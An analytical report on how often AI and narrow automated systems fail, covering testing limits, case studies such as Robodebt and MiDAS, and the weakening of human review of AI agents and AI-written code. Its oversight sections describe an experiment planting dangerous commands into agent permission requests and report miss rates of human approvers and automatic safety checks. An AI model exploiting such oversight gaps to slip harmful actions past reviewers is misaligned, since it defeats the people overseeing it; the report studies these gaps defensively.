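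A developer could instead test 30,000 questions drawn at random from everything users ask. If the system handled all of them correctly, its average failure rate would probably be below 1 in 10,000. But a kind of question that makes up one use in a thousand would appear only about 30 times, so its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The low average would therefore not show that the system is reliable on rare questions where errors are dangerous, such as those about drug doses for infants.

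Skills transfer between the thousand tasks, which weakens this argument. A model that reads a lease accurately will probably read an employment contract accurately too. If the thousand tasks depended on only 20 underlying skills, 600,000 tests might be enough. However, testers would first have to show that tasks that depend on the same skill fail together. The psychiatry results give reason for doubt, since the same model was strong at classifying disorders and much weaker at planning treatment for them.

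Data gathered after release can also fill the gap. A chatbot with a billion uses a week passes 30 million uses in about five hours, while the hospital's X-ray software needs eight weeks to reach 30,000 scans. This gives a popular general-purpose system a clear advantage over a rarely used narrow tool. But a use counts as a clean test only if somebody finds out whether the answer was right. Most chatbot users never report back, and some never learn that an answer was wrong. Users also bear the risk while the developer gathers the data.

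Narrow tools have a version of the same problem. The skin-cancer app in Arnold and Toner's scenario did one job, but its developer had failed to test it on patients with dark skin, which was in effect a separate task. The 3/n rule describes what testers know rather than how often a system fails, so a general-purpose model may be very reliable at an untested task even though its users have no good evidence of it.

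### Use outside the tested domain

A system's overall failure rate depends partly on how often people use it outside its operating domain, where specialised models may do particularly badly. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* suggests that training on a narrow set of medical texts can make a model worse at broader questions and weaken its general reasoning. This loss can be small, however. On general tests, MedGemma did only slightly worse than general-purpose models of the same size.

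The imaging study by Zhong and colleagues tested models on kinds of image largely missing from the medical models' reported training data, such as one type of eye scan. After the same light training, general-purpose models often matched or outperformed the medical models on these images, so specialising on common scans had not reliably prepared the medical models for unusual ones.

General-purpose systems may therefore degrade less outside their tested domain, but people also use them outside it far more often. These two effects can cancel out, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a general-purpose system fails on 2% of uses inside its tested domain and 5% of uses outside it, and 30% of its uses fall outside. Its overall failure rate is 2.9%. Suppose a narrow tool fails on 1% of uses inside its domain and 20% outside. If 1% of its uses fall outside the domain, its overall failure rate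 is 1.2%. If 10% do, its rate rises to 2.9%, the same as the general-purpose system's.

### When an update changes the system

Test results apply to the version tested. Feng and colleagues note that performance changes as companies update their systems, and OpenEvidence gave no version number for the tool they evaluated. A hospital relying on the results would have no simple way to check whether it was using the same version.

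Updates usually aim to make a system better overall, but they can make it worse at a particular task. *KlinikeBench* tested several generations of the same models:

| Older and newer model | Cases fully right | Correct diagnoses | Essential questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 9.9% → 8.4% | 82.3% → 83.8% | 76.7% → 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 → 5.5 | 29.4% → 28.8% | 90.7% → 90.7% | 89.9% → 84.4% |
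| Gemini 3.5 Flash → 3.7 Flash | 15.6% → 10.8% | 75.7% → 79.9% | 76.6% → 67.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 10.8% → 18.9% | 79.9% → 80.8% | 67.1% → 76.5% |

The Claude models differ so little in their share of fully correct cases that the differences could be chance. The change from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash is larger and more worrying. The newer model made more correct diagnoses but asked fewer of the essential questions, and its share of fully correct cases was almost a third lower. A clinic that checked only diagnoses after the update would have concluded that the system had improved.

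An update to a narrow tool, such as X-ray software, can also introduce errors, but its maker can repeat its 30,000 tests. The developer of a general-purpose system would have to repeat 30 million to get the same assurance for every task, and one update may reach all the system's users at once.

### General-purpose models confined to one task

Many products, like the insurer's chatbot, fall between general-purpose systems and narrow tools. A company can restrict a general-purpose model to one task by giving it written instructions, making it answer from a fixed set of documents, training it further on the task, or blocking anything outside the task.

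Several of the comparisons suggest that this kind of product makes fewer errors. The clinical tools in *First, do NOHARM*, which look up sources before answering, had the lowest rates of potential severe harm. In the Stanford study, legal products that combined a language model with a legal database made fewer errors than GPT-4 alone. GPT-5-Codex did much better at refactoring than the model OpenAI developed it from. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's results to engineering for a particular group of users, and say that general-purpose models could serve the same purpose.

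The imaging study comes closer to isolating the effect of adaptation. For diagnosis, Zhong and colleagues left the general-purpose model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it, so the combined system could only choose among the diagnoses for that task. It often matched or beat a medical model that had received far more medical training but none on the specific task.

In all these cases, however, the developers both limited the model and gave it better sources, examples of the task or more suitable instructions. None of the studies kept a model's sources and training the same and compared its errors on a task when it could also do other tasks and when it could not. There is good evidence that adapting a model to a task lowers its error rate, but almost none that preventing it from doing other things does.

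Confining the system to one task has two other benefits that do not depend on a lower error rate. It prevents the accidents the system would have caused on other tasks, and it makes proper testing practical, because the insurer needs 30,000 error-free tests about policies rather than 30 million about everything. Both benefits depend on the limit holding. If the chatbot has only an instruction to discuss insurance, a customer who asks whether a medicine is safe to take before a medical examination may still get an answer, and the insurer will not have tested how good such answers are.

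## How much harm have narrow systems done?

Restricting a system to one task makes thorough testing practical, but does not by itself make the system safe. In several well-documented cases, inadequately tested single-task programs cut disabled people's care, or led to people being accused of fraud or billed for money they did not owe. Some of these programs affected tens of thousands of people or more.

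### The CSET sample

The broadest evidence comes from Hoffmann, who identified six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses. Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200. Three are the unintentional mechanisms already described, and the other three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of systems designed for something else, and attacks on AI systems.

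AI failure (errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias) played a part in 89 of the 200 incidents and was by far the most common mechanism. Many of Hoffmann's examples are single-purpose systems. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. In Chicago, a system that listens for gunshots sent police out about 70 times a day, and officers took longer to reach people who had called for help.

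Hoffmann's claim that harm correlates only weakly with capability is based on examples like these. They show that a system can do serious harm without being very capable, but calculating a correlation requires measuring each system's capability, which Hoffmann did not do. Hoffmann also did not divide the 200 incidents between narrow and general-purpose systems, so the 89 failures may include any mixture of the two.

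Even with that division, comparing accident rates would require counts of how often each kind of system is used. Suppose narrow tools caused 160 of the 200 incidents and general-purpose systems caused 40. If narrow tools also accounted for 95% of all uses, general-purpose systems would have almost five times as many incidents per use. But if each kind accounted for half of all uses, narrow tools would have four times as many incidents per use.

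The database grew by more than half between 2023 and when Hoffmann drew the sample, so up to two-thirds of its entries were already there when chatbots had only just come into wide use. Most AI used before then was narrow, so narrow systems would account for most of the older records even if general-purpose systems were much more dangerous. The press is also more likely to report striking events.

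Court judgments and audits give a better idea of how single-purpose systems do harm, and how much. Of the five systems below, only the voice recognition software in the UK probably used machine learning. The other four, in Arkansas, Michigan and Australia and at the US trading firm Knight Capital, followed fixed rules written by people. They count as narrow tools because each automated one defined task, but they are weak evidence about narrow machine-learning systems, such as software that reads X-rays.

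### Home care in Arkansas

In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using a program to set how many hours of home care elderly and disabled people received. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgement. According to the department's *Court Ordered Information*, federal officials had approved the care scheme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The program sorted people into groups by their answers to a health questionnaire and set their hours accordingly.

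Many people lost hours of care although their health had not changed. Plaintiffs in a case that reached the state's Supreme Court said their hours had fallen by 43% on average, according to the summary in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. These cuts alone do not prove an error, since a state may choose to provide less care, but the program also mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Hoffmann reports that this led to wrong calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries. The scheme served about 8,800 people in 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). If the 19% rate applies to all of them, roughly 1,700 people received the wrong number of hours.

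People complained throughout, but neither the department nor its supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Stopping the program was also difficult. A judge barred its use in May 2018 because the department had not given the public adequate notice. The department then adopted an emergency rule and kept using the program, and the state's Supreme Court ruled 5–2 that it had complied with the judge's order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department also could not simply go back to relying on nurses' judgment, because a federal official said in an email that her agency would not approve a method based on professional discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

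Nobody has estimated the dollar value of the missing care. The state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit by three disabled people who said it had improperly cut services under the same scheme (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023), but that sum is a poor measure of what everyone else lost.

### English tests in the UK

In 2014 a BBC documentary showed people cheating on an English test that many foreign students needed for a visa. Fluent speakers were taking the spoken part for other candidates. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the US non-profit that provided the test, used voice recognition software to look for the same voice in different candidates' recordings. Two trained listeners then checked each match.

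The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) shows that the software flagged 88% of about 66,000 tests, not the 97% that Hoffmann reports. The 97% is the share of UK tests that ETS finally classed as invalid (58%) or questionable (39%), after also reviewing the patterns at each test centre. Hoffmann attributes the failure partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. That may have played a part, but the audit also shows that the listeners rejected 42% of the software's matches.

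No one knows how many people were wrongly accused. An expert hired by the National Union of Students suggested it could be up to 2,000, while an expert commissioned by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, estimated fewer than 350. Neither expert knew what software ETS had used. ETS had not tried the software on this test beforehand or set up a control group, so the Home Office's expert started from the 2% error rate in a pilot for a different test.

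Much of the alleged cheating was real. Courts convicted 25 people of organising it, and 92% of people with invalid results had scores that indicated fluent English. But for two years the Home Office revoked the visas of people with invalid results without asking an expert to check the method. By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, about 2,500 of them by force, although some had left for unrelated reasons. The Home Office estimated that it had spent £21 million.

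Innocent people found it hard to clear their names. The Home Office told one student that he had taken the test in Leicester, but he produced bank records showing he was in London that day. He learned that this was not evidence of innocence, because someone else could have taken the test for him. People who appealed won about 40% of cases, often on human rights grounds such as family life. The National Audit Office found that the Home Office had analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. In 17% of those, the person had proved their innocence, and in another 57% the Home Office had failed to prove cheating.

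### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

From October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. Claimants in a federal lawsuit alleged that the program spread their quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, which made it look as if they had worked while claiming benefits. They also alleged that it treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, even when the agency had sent it to an online account the person no longer used. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the program's conclusions and that large fines had been imposed automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024).

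The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS applies only to fraud findings that no person had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Michigan recorded about 50,000 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. By the time the article appeared, the state had accepted that over 20,000 of them, or at least 40%, were false, and it was still checking others. The program had also searched six years of earlier claims, so some people faced accusations about benefits they had received as far back as 2007.

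The agency announced refunds of $20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*. The State of Michigan (2022) later agreed to pay another $20 million to people whose property it had seized without due process. A court gave the agreement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the period of false findings ended. By then, some of the accused had gone bankrupt.

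### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar shortcut on a larger scale. Between July 2015 and November 2019, it compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their tax records. Those records gave a total for a longer period, often a year, so the program divided it evenly between fortnights.

Suppose a student receives benefits for half the year while earning nothing, then works for the other half and earns A$26,000. The program would spread that income over 26 fortnights and calculate that the student had A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. Students in this position owed nothing but had to send evidence to explain the difference. If none arrived, the government demanded repayment. An expert who wrote a report on the scheme notes in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and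 the academic year don't coincide.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money when officials recalculated their debts properly, so not all of the A$1.763 billion was false debt. The government agreed to pay A$112 million in a 2021 settlement and up to A$548.5 million more in the new settlement. The judge also noted many documented deaths connected with the debts.

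Robodebt may not have been an accident. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. A public inquiry later released thousands of documents, and the people suing added a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties settled before that claim went to trial. Hoffmann's rule for unclear cases would still count the harm as unintentional, but a better program would not have fixed the legal problem with income averaging. The government had received legal advice against the practice and had lost numerous tribunal cases over it.

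### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, fined the firm the following year and published an account of the failure. Knight had eight servers sending customers' orders to stock exchanges, but a technician installed new software on only seven. The eighth still had a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had reused an old setting to mark a new type of order, and on the eighth server that setting switched the old function back on.

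The function was supposed to send small orders until it had bought or sold the number of shares a customer wanted. An earlier change to the software had stopped it from receiving the running count, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse.

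### What the cases have in common

In each case, one fault affected many decisions. A caseworker who misunderstands irregular earnings may harm the people on her own list, and a colleague may notice the mistake. Robodebt applied the same misunderstanding across a national benefits system. The number of people a narrow tool can harm depends on how widely an organisation uses it, so even a very simple program can harm many people if a government uses it on everyone who receives a benefit.

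In the four public-sector cases, the people harmed also had to do much of the work of finding errors. A disabled person in Arkansas could see that her care hours had fallen but not how the program had treated her diabetes. An Australian on benefits might need payslips from a job held several years earlier. These people were often the least able to afford a lawyer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry, recommended a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, publication of the rules behind them, and a body with the power to audit them.

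Complaints usually came long before the correction. Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government continued it for almost three more years. Knight stopped its program within an hour. Knight probably acted faster largely because it was losing money on every bad trade, while the Australian and Michigan governments collected money from false debts until courts and public pressure forced them to pay it back.

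Lawyers, auditors and journalists examined these cases because they had gone badly. There is no comparable count of narrow programs that check benefit claims or route trades for years without serious trouble, so these cases show how large a loss can be but not how often to expect one.

### Would a general-purpose system have done worse?

None of these losses required a system with broad capabilities. A general-purpose system that issued debts to 433,000 people without human review would have exposed them to the same kind of harm. If officials had told it to average annual income, it would have produced the same false debts, and the scheme would have been just as unlawful. A general-purpose voice model would also have needed a proper trial before anyone relied on it to revoke a visa.

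A general-purpose system might have made fewer errors on some tasks. It could read a letter explaining that a student had worked only over the summer, which Robodebt's formula could not take into account. It might also detect that a questionnaire had gone to an abandoned account, but only if the agency gave it that information and asked it to check.

Faults would probably be harder to find in a general-purpose model. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, so testing a few invented claimants with irregular jobs would have exposed the averaging error. In Arkansas, people who inspected the software could find the mistakes about diabetes and cerebral palsy and work out whom they affected. A general-purpose model has no single line of code for diabetes, and it may treat two people with the same condition differently. A lawyer who proved one decision wrong would then have less reason to expect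 the same error in a thousand others, and an agency would find it harder to identify everyone it owed money.

The most direct effect of breadth would be to make reuse easier. Extending MiDAS from unemployment claims to applications for housing or disability support would have meant writing new rules. An agency could use a general-purpose system for all three with much less work. If the agency kept the same weak review and appeals, more people would be exposed to the system's mistakes, and each new task would bring kinds of error that nobody had looked for in the first one.

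## How much human review remains, and does it catch errors?

The formula for expected losses represents human review as d, the share of failures that somebody catches in time. d depends on how often people check and how often a check finds the error. If staff read half of a system's outputs and spot 80% of the errors in what they read, d is 40%.

Most data on how often people check AI systems' work comes from software development, where programs log nearly every approval. Evidence on whether checking catches errors comes mainly from medicine and driving.

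### How often people check

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Early in 2026, it asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

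Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. An interruption shows that somebody was watching, but not necessarily that they had caught an error. In 32% of interruptions, the user corrected Claude or supplied missing technical context, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

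Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic's staff found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

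Only 0.8% of the actions (one in 125) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but an agent may take hundreds of actions on a single request.

Asking for permission does not guarantee much scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. The 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer might approve just as many. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing permission requests, by default, with a software check that blocks risky actions, so this form of human review is already becoming less common.

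Review of finished code has also thinned. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can examine before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, the researchers' main estimate of the increase linked to AI use was 46%.

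The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times what it had been, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

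These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests was also growing. If the "before" shares apply to early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the total grew faster.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. This is some evidence that the missing human review had caught few errors, or that automated review made up for it. But developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. The researchers had no data on service failures or on defects that stayed in the product. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-written.

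Other software projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use received human review throughout the period. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

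*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of some 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular public projects had no recorded review, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. AI-written code may also take people more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

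In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers at a large multinational company said that larger and more numerous pull requests, pressure to produce, and authors who took little care with their own code led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some companies have deliberately stopped human review. The same paper quotes an instruction from the software company StrongDM that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

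### Why people miss a machine's errors

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on two kinds of error caused by automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as a doctor who prescribes the wrong dose because a chatbot suggested it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A radiologist could do this by skimming an X-ray that the software marked as clear.

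*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why supervising automation is difficult. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to make sure the automation works. That person has to stay alert although almost nothing happens, and laboratory research had already shown that even motivated people struggle to do this for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose practice at the job, so they are less prepared to take over when the machine fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most investment in training.

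Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together later studies from aviation, medicine and the military in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They distinguished automation bias from complacency, in which people monitor a system too little. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts, they explained both by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one that seems to be going well. This is often a sensible use of time, which may be why they found the problem in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice did not remove it.

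All of this can happen with narrow tools too, but a general-purpose system could be harder to check because people can ask a chatbot about subjects they know little about. Research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* found that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. Fluent, confident prose might add to the problem, although *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

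### Experiments with wrong AI advice

A simple way to measure automation bias is to give professionals deliberately wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, did this with 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. One group was offered correct ChatGPT advice on six written cases, while the other was offered advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The second group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower, even though consulting the advice was voluntary.

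*From model failure to system harm* reports an earlier randomised study of 457 clinicians that found a similar result with a narrow tool. Systematically biased AI advice reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them images that explained the advice did not significantly reduce this loss.

The rate at which professionals agree with wrong AI advice can overstate its influence, because some would have made the same mistake unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, another randomised study, reports that doctors reached the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 simulated consultations (56.9%) when they were shown it, and in 40.4% when it was hidden. The 16.5-point difference was not statistically significant, so the trial is compatible with a substantial effect or with none.

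Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even very experienced reviewers still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's rating. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The system was simulated, and the researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product.

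Citing sources gives a doctor something to check, which might help them catch an AI system's errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. The study did not randomise them to different groups.

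With AI assistance, doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right answers changed to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Doctors resisted the wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that doctors were checking the sources and that a misleading source could keep them from catching the error.

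*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of these, and in 12 of the 120 (10%), a pathologist adopted the wrong output in a way that met the researchers' definition of harm. Those 12 cases are only 0.2% of all assessments, but that rate includes the assessments where the AI made no error to adopt. The 10% rate is better than in most of the other studies, and the pathologists were working on a task they knew well.

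Experiments may also overstate over-reliance on AI in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between notes by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the researchers did not plant errors, so they could not measure how many the doctors would have caught. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of them. It also found that some clinicians dismissed alerts or distrusted a system after seeing it make a mistake.

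The largest test of people approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Since most testers approved a request they should have refused, the 97% approval rate may also include requests that people should have refused.

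The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want an automatic alternative to look good. Even so, the decline over a session fits what Bainbridge would have predicted, and someone checking a real agent may face the same stream of mostly harmless requests.

### Drivers who stop watching

Driver-assistance systems are a real-world case with much higher stakes. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed an investigation in which it had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car struck a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. NHTSA identified at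 least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. "Misuse" here includes inattention, so these crashes can still be accidents.

NHTSA concluded that drivers expected more from Autopilot than it could do, and that Tesla's methods for keeping them engaged were too weak. The system relied heavily on detecting force on the steering wheel, which can show that a driver's hands are on the wheel but not that the driver is looking at the road. Similarly, an approval click or a pull request review without comments doesn't show that the reviewer paid attention to what they approved.

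In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings and controls. NHTSA opened a second inquiry when it closed the first, partly because cars with the new software had also crashed. A company can therefore struggle to restore drivers' attention with more reminders once drivers have learned that they rarely need to intervene.

These findings do not give a crash rate, because NHTSA investigated crashes, not all miles driven with Autopilot. Drivers who intervened in time are mostly missing from the data. The crashes do show that complacency can be fatal even when the task is narrow, the danger is visible and the person watching is often the one who will get hurt. A person who approves an agent's work on somebody else's account has less reason to stay alert.

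### When better accuracy does not reduce accidents

A more accurate system can weaken review in two ways. Errors become rarer, so reviewers get less practice at finding them and have less reason to look. Wu and colleagues make this point about medical advice, where high accuracy can increase the risk that doctors accept the remaining errors. People also tend to use a better system more, and reviewers do not automatically get more time to check the additional output.

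Suppose reviewers have time to check H outputs properly, chosen at random, and find a share q of the errors in those. The system produces N outputs with an error rate of p. Then:

Accidents = p × (N − H × q)

A hypothetical insurer uses AI to draft 10,000 decisions a year, 4% of which contain a harmful error. Its staff can properly check 8,000 decisions and find 90% of the errors in them. They catch 288 of the 400 errors, and the other 112 lead to accidents. The insurer then buys a system with half the error rate and uses it for twice as many decisions, with the same staff.

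| | Decisions | Errors | Errors caught | Accidents | Accidents per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 10,000 | 400 | 288 | 112 | 11.2 |
| New system, same quality of checking | 20,000 | 400 | 144 | 256 | 12.8 |
| New system, less attentive checking (60% found) | 20,000 | 400 | 96 | 304 | 15.2 |

The new system makes half as many errors per decision, but accidents per decision still rise because staff now check only 40% of decisions instead of 80%. To keep total accidents at 112 with staff checking 40% of decisions just as carefully, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, less than a quarter of the old rate. If volume had stayed at 10,000 and staff had still checked 80% of decisions with the same care, halving the error rate would have halved the accidents.

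The example is severe because the original review was good. Where reviewers catch very few errors, there is little protection to lose, and better accuracy would reduce the accident rate almost in proportion. That may be one reason He and colleagues found that the revert rate stayed flat at the company they studied. Hiring more reviewers would also restore the balance, although it would use up some of the money the AI saved.

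### Selective checking, agents that ask and software that checks

Experienced users may supervise better than the auto-approval figures suggest. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The improvement may have come from better models rather than better supervision, but it suggests that fewer interventions do not always mean worse work.

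Choosing which decisions to check can greatly reduce accidents. Suppose the insurer's staff could identify the riskiest 40% of decisions, and these contained 80% of the errors. Checking them as carefully as before would catch 288 errors and bring accidents back to 112. But the staff would need a reliable way to tell which decisions were risky, and the results from Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent's stated confidence would not be enough.

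An agent can also pause and ask for help. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before an action. Stopping to ask helps when the system can detect its own uncertainty, but doesn't catch errors it makes with confidence. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

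Software can replace some human review. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 commands that people had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have interrupted users a great many times. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in the users or their tasks might explain part of the gap.

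Software checks miss some errors, including about one in nine of the planted commands. A checking model may also share a weakness with the model it checks. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. Developers in the *Level Up!* survey found AI review useful for quality and speed, but those who had adopted it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume.

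Human review can even add errors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases and let some of them use GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. GPT-4 is now an old model, but *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with AI outperformed doctors using conventional resources but did not clearly outperform AI alone. Written cases favour the AI because someone has already examined the patient and decided which details to include.

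A reviewer's own mistakes matter more as a system improves. Suppose a system errs in 1% of cases, and reviewers catch half of those errors but also turn one correct answer in 200 into a wrong one. In 10,000 cases, they prevent 50 errors and introduce about 50, so the total number of errors barely changes. With a system that errs in 10% of cases, the same reviewers would prevent 500 errors and introduce 45.

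### Laws that rely on human oversight

Many governments let officials use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy. A rule against "solely" automated decisions may also achieve little if an official can satisfy it by signing off on each result.

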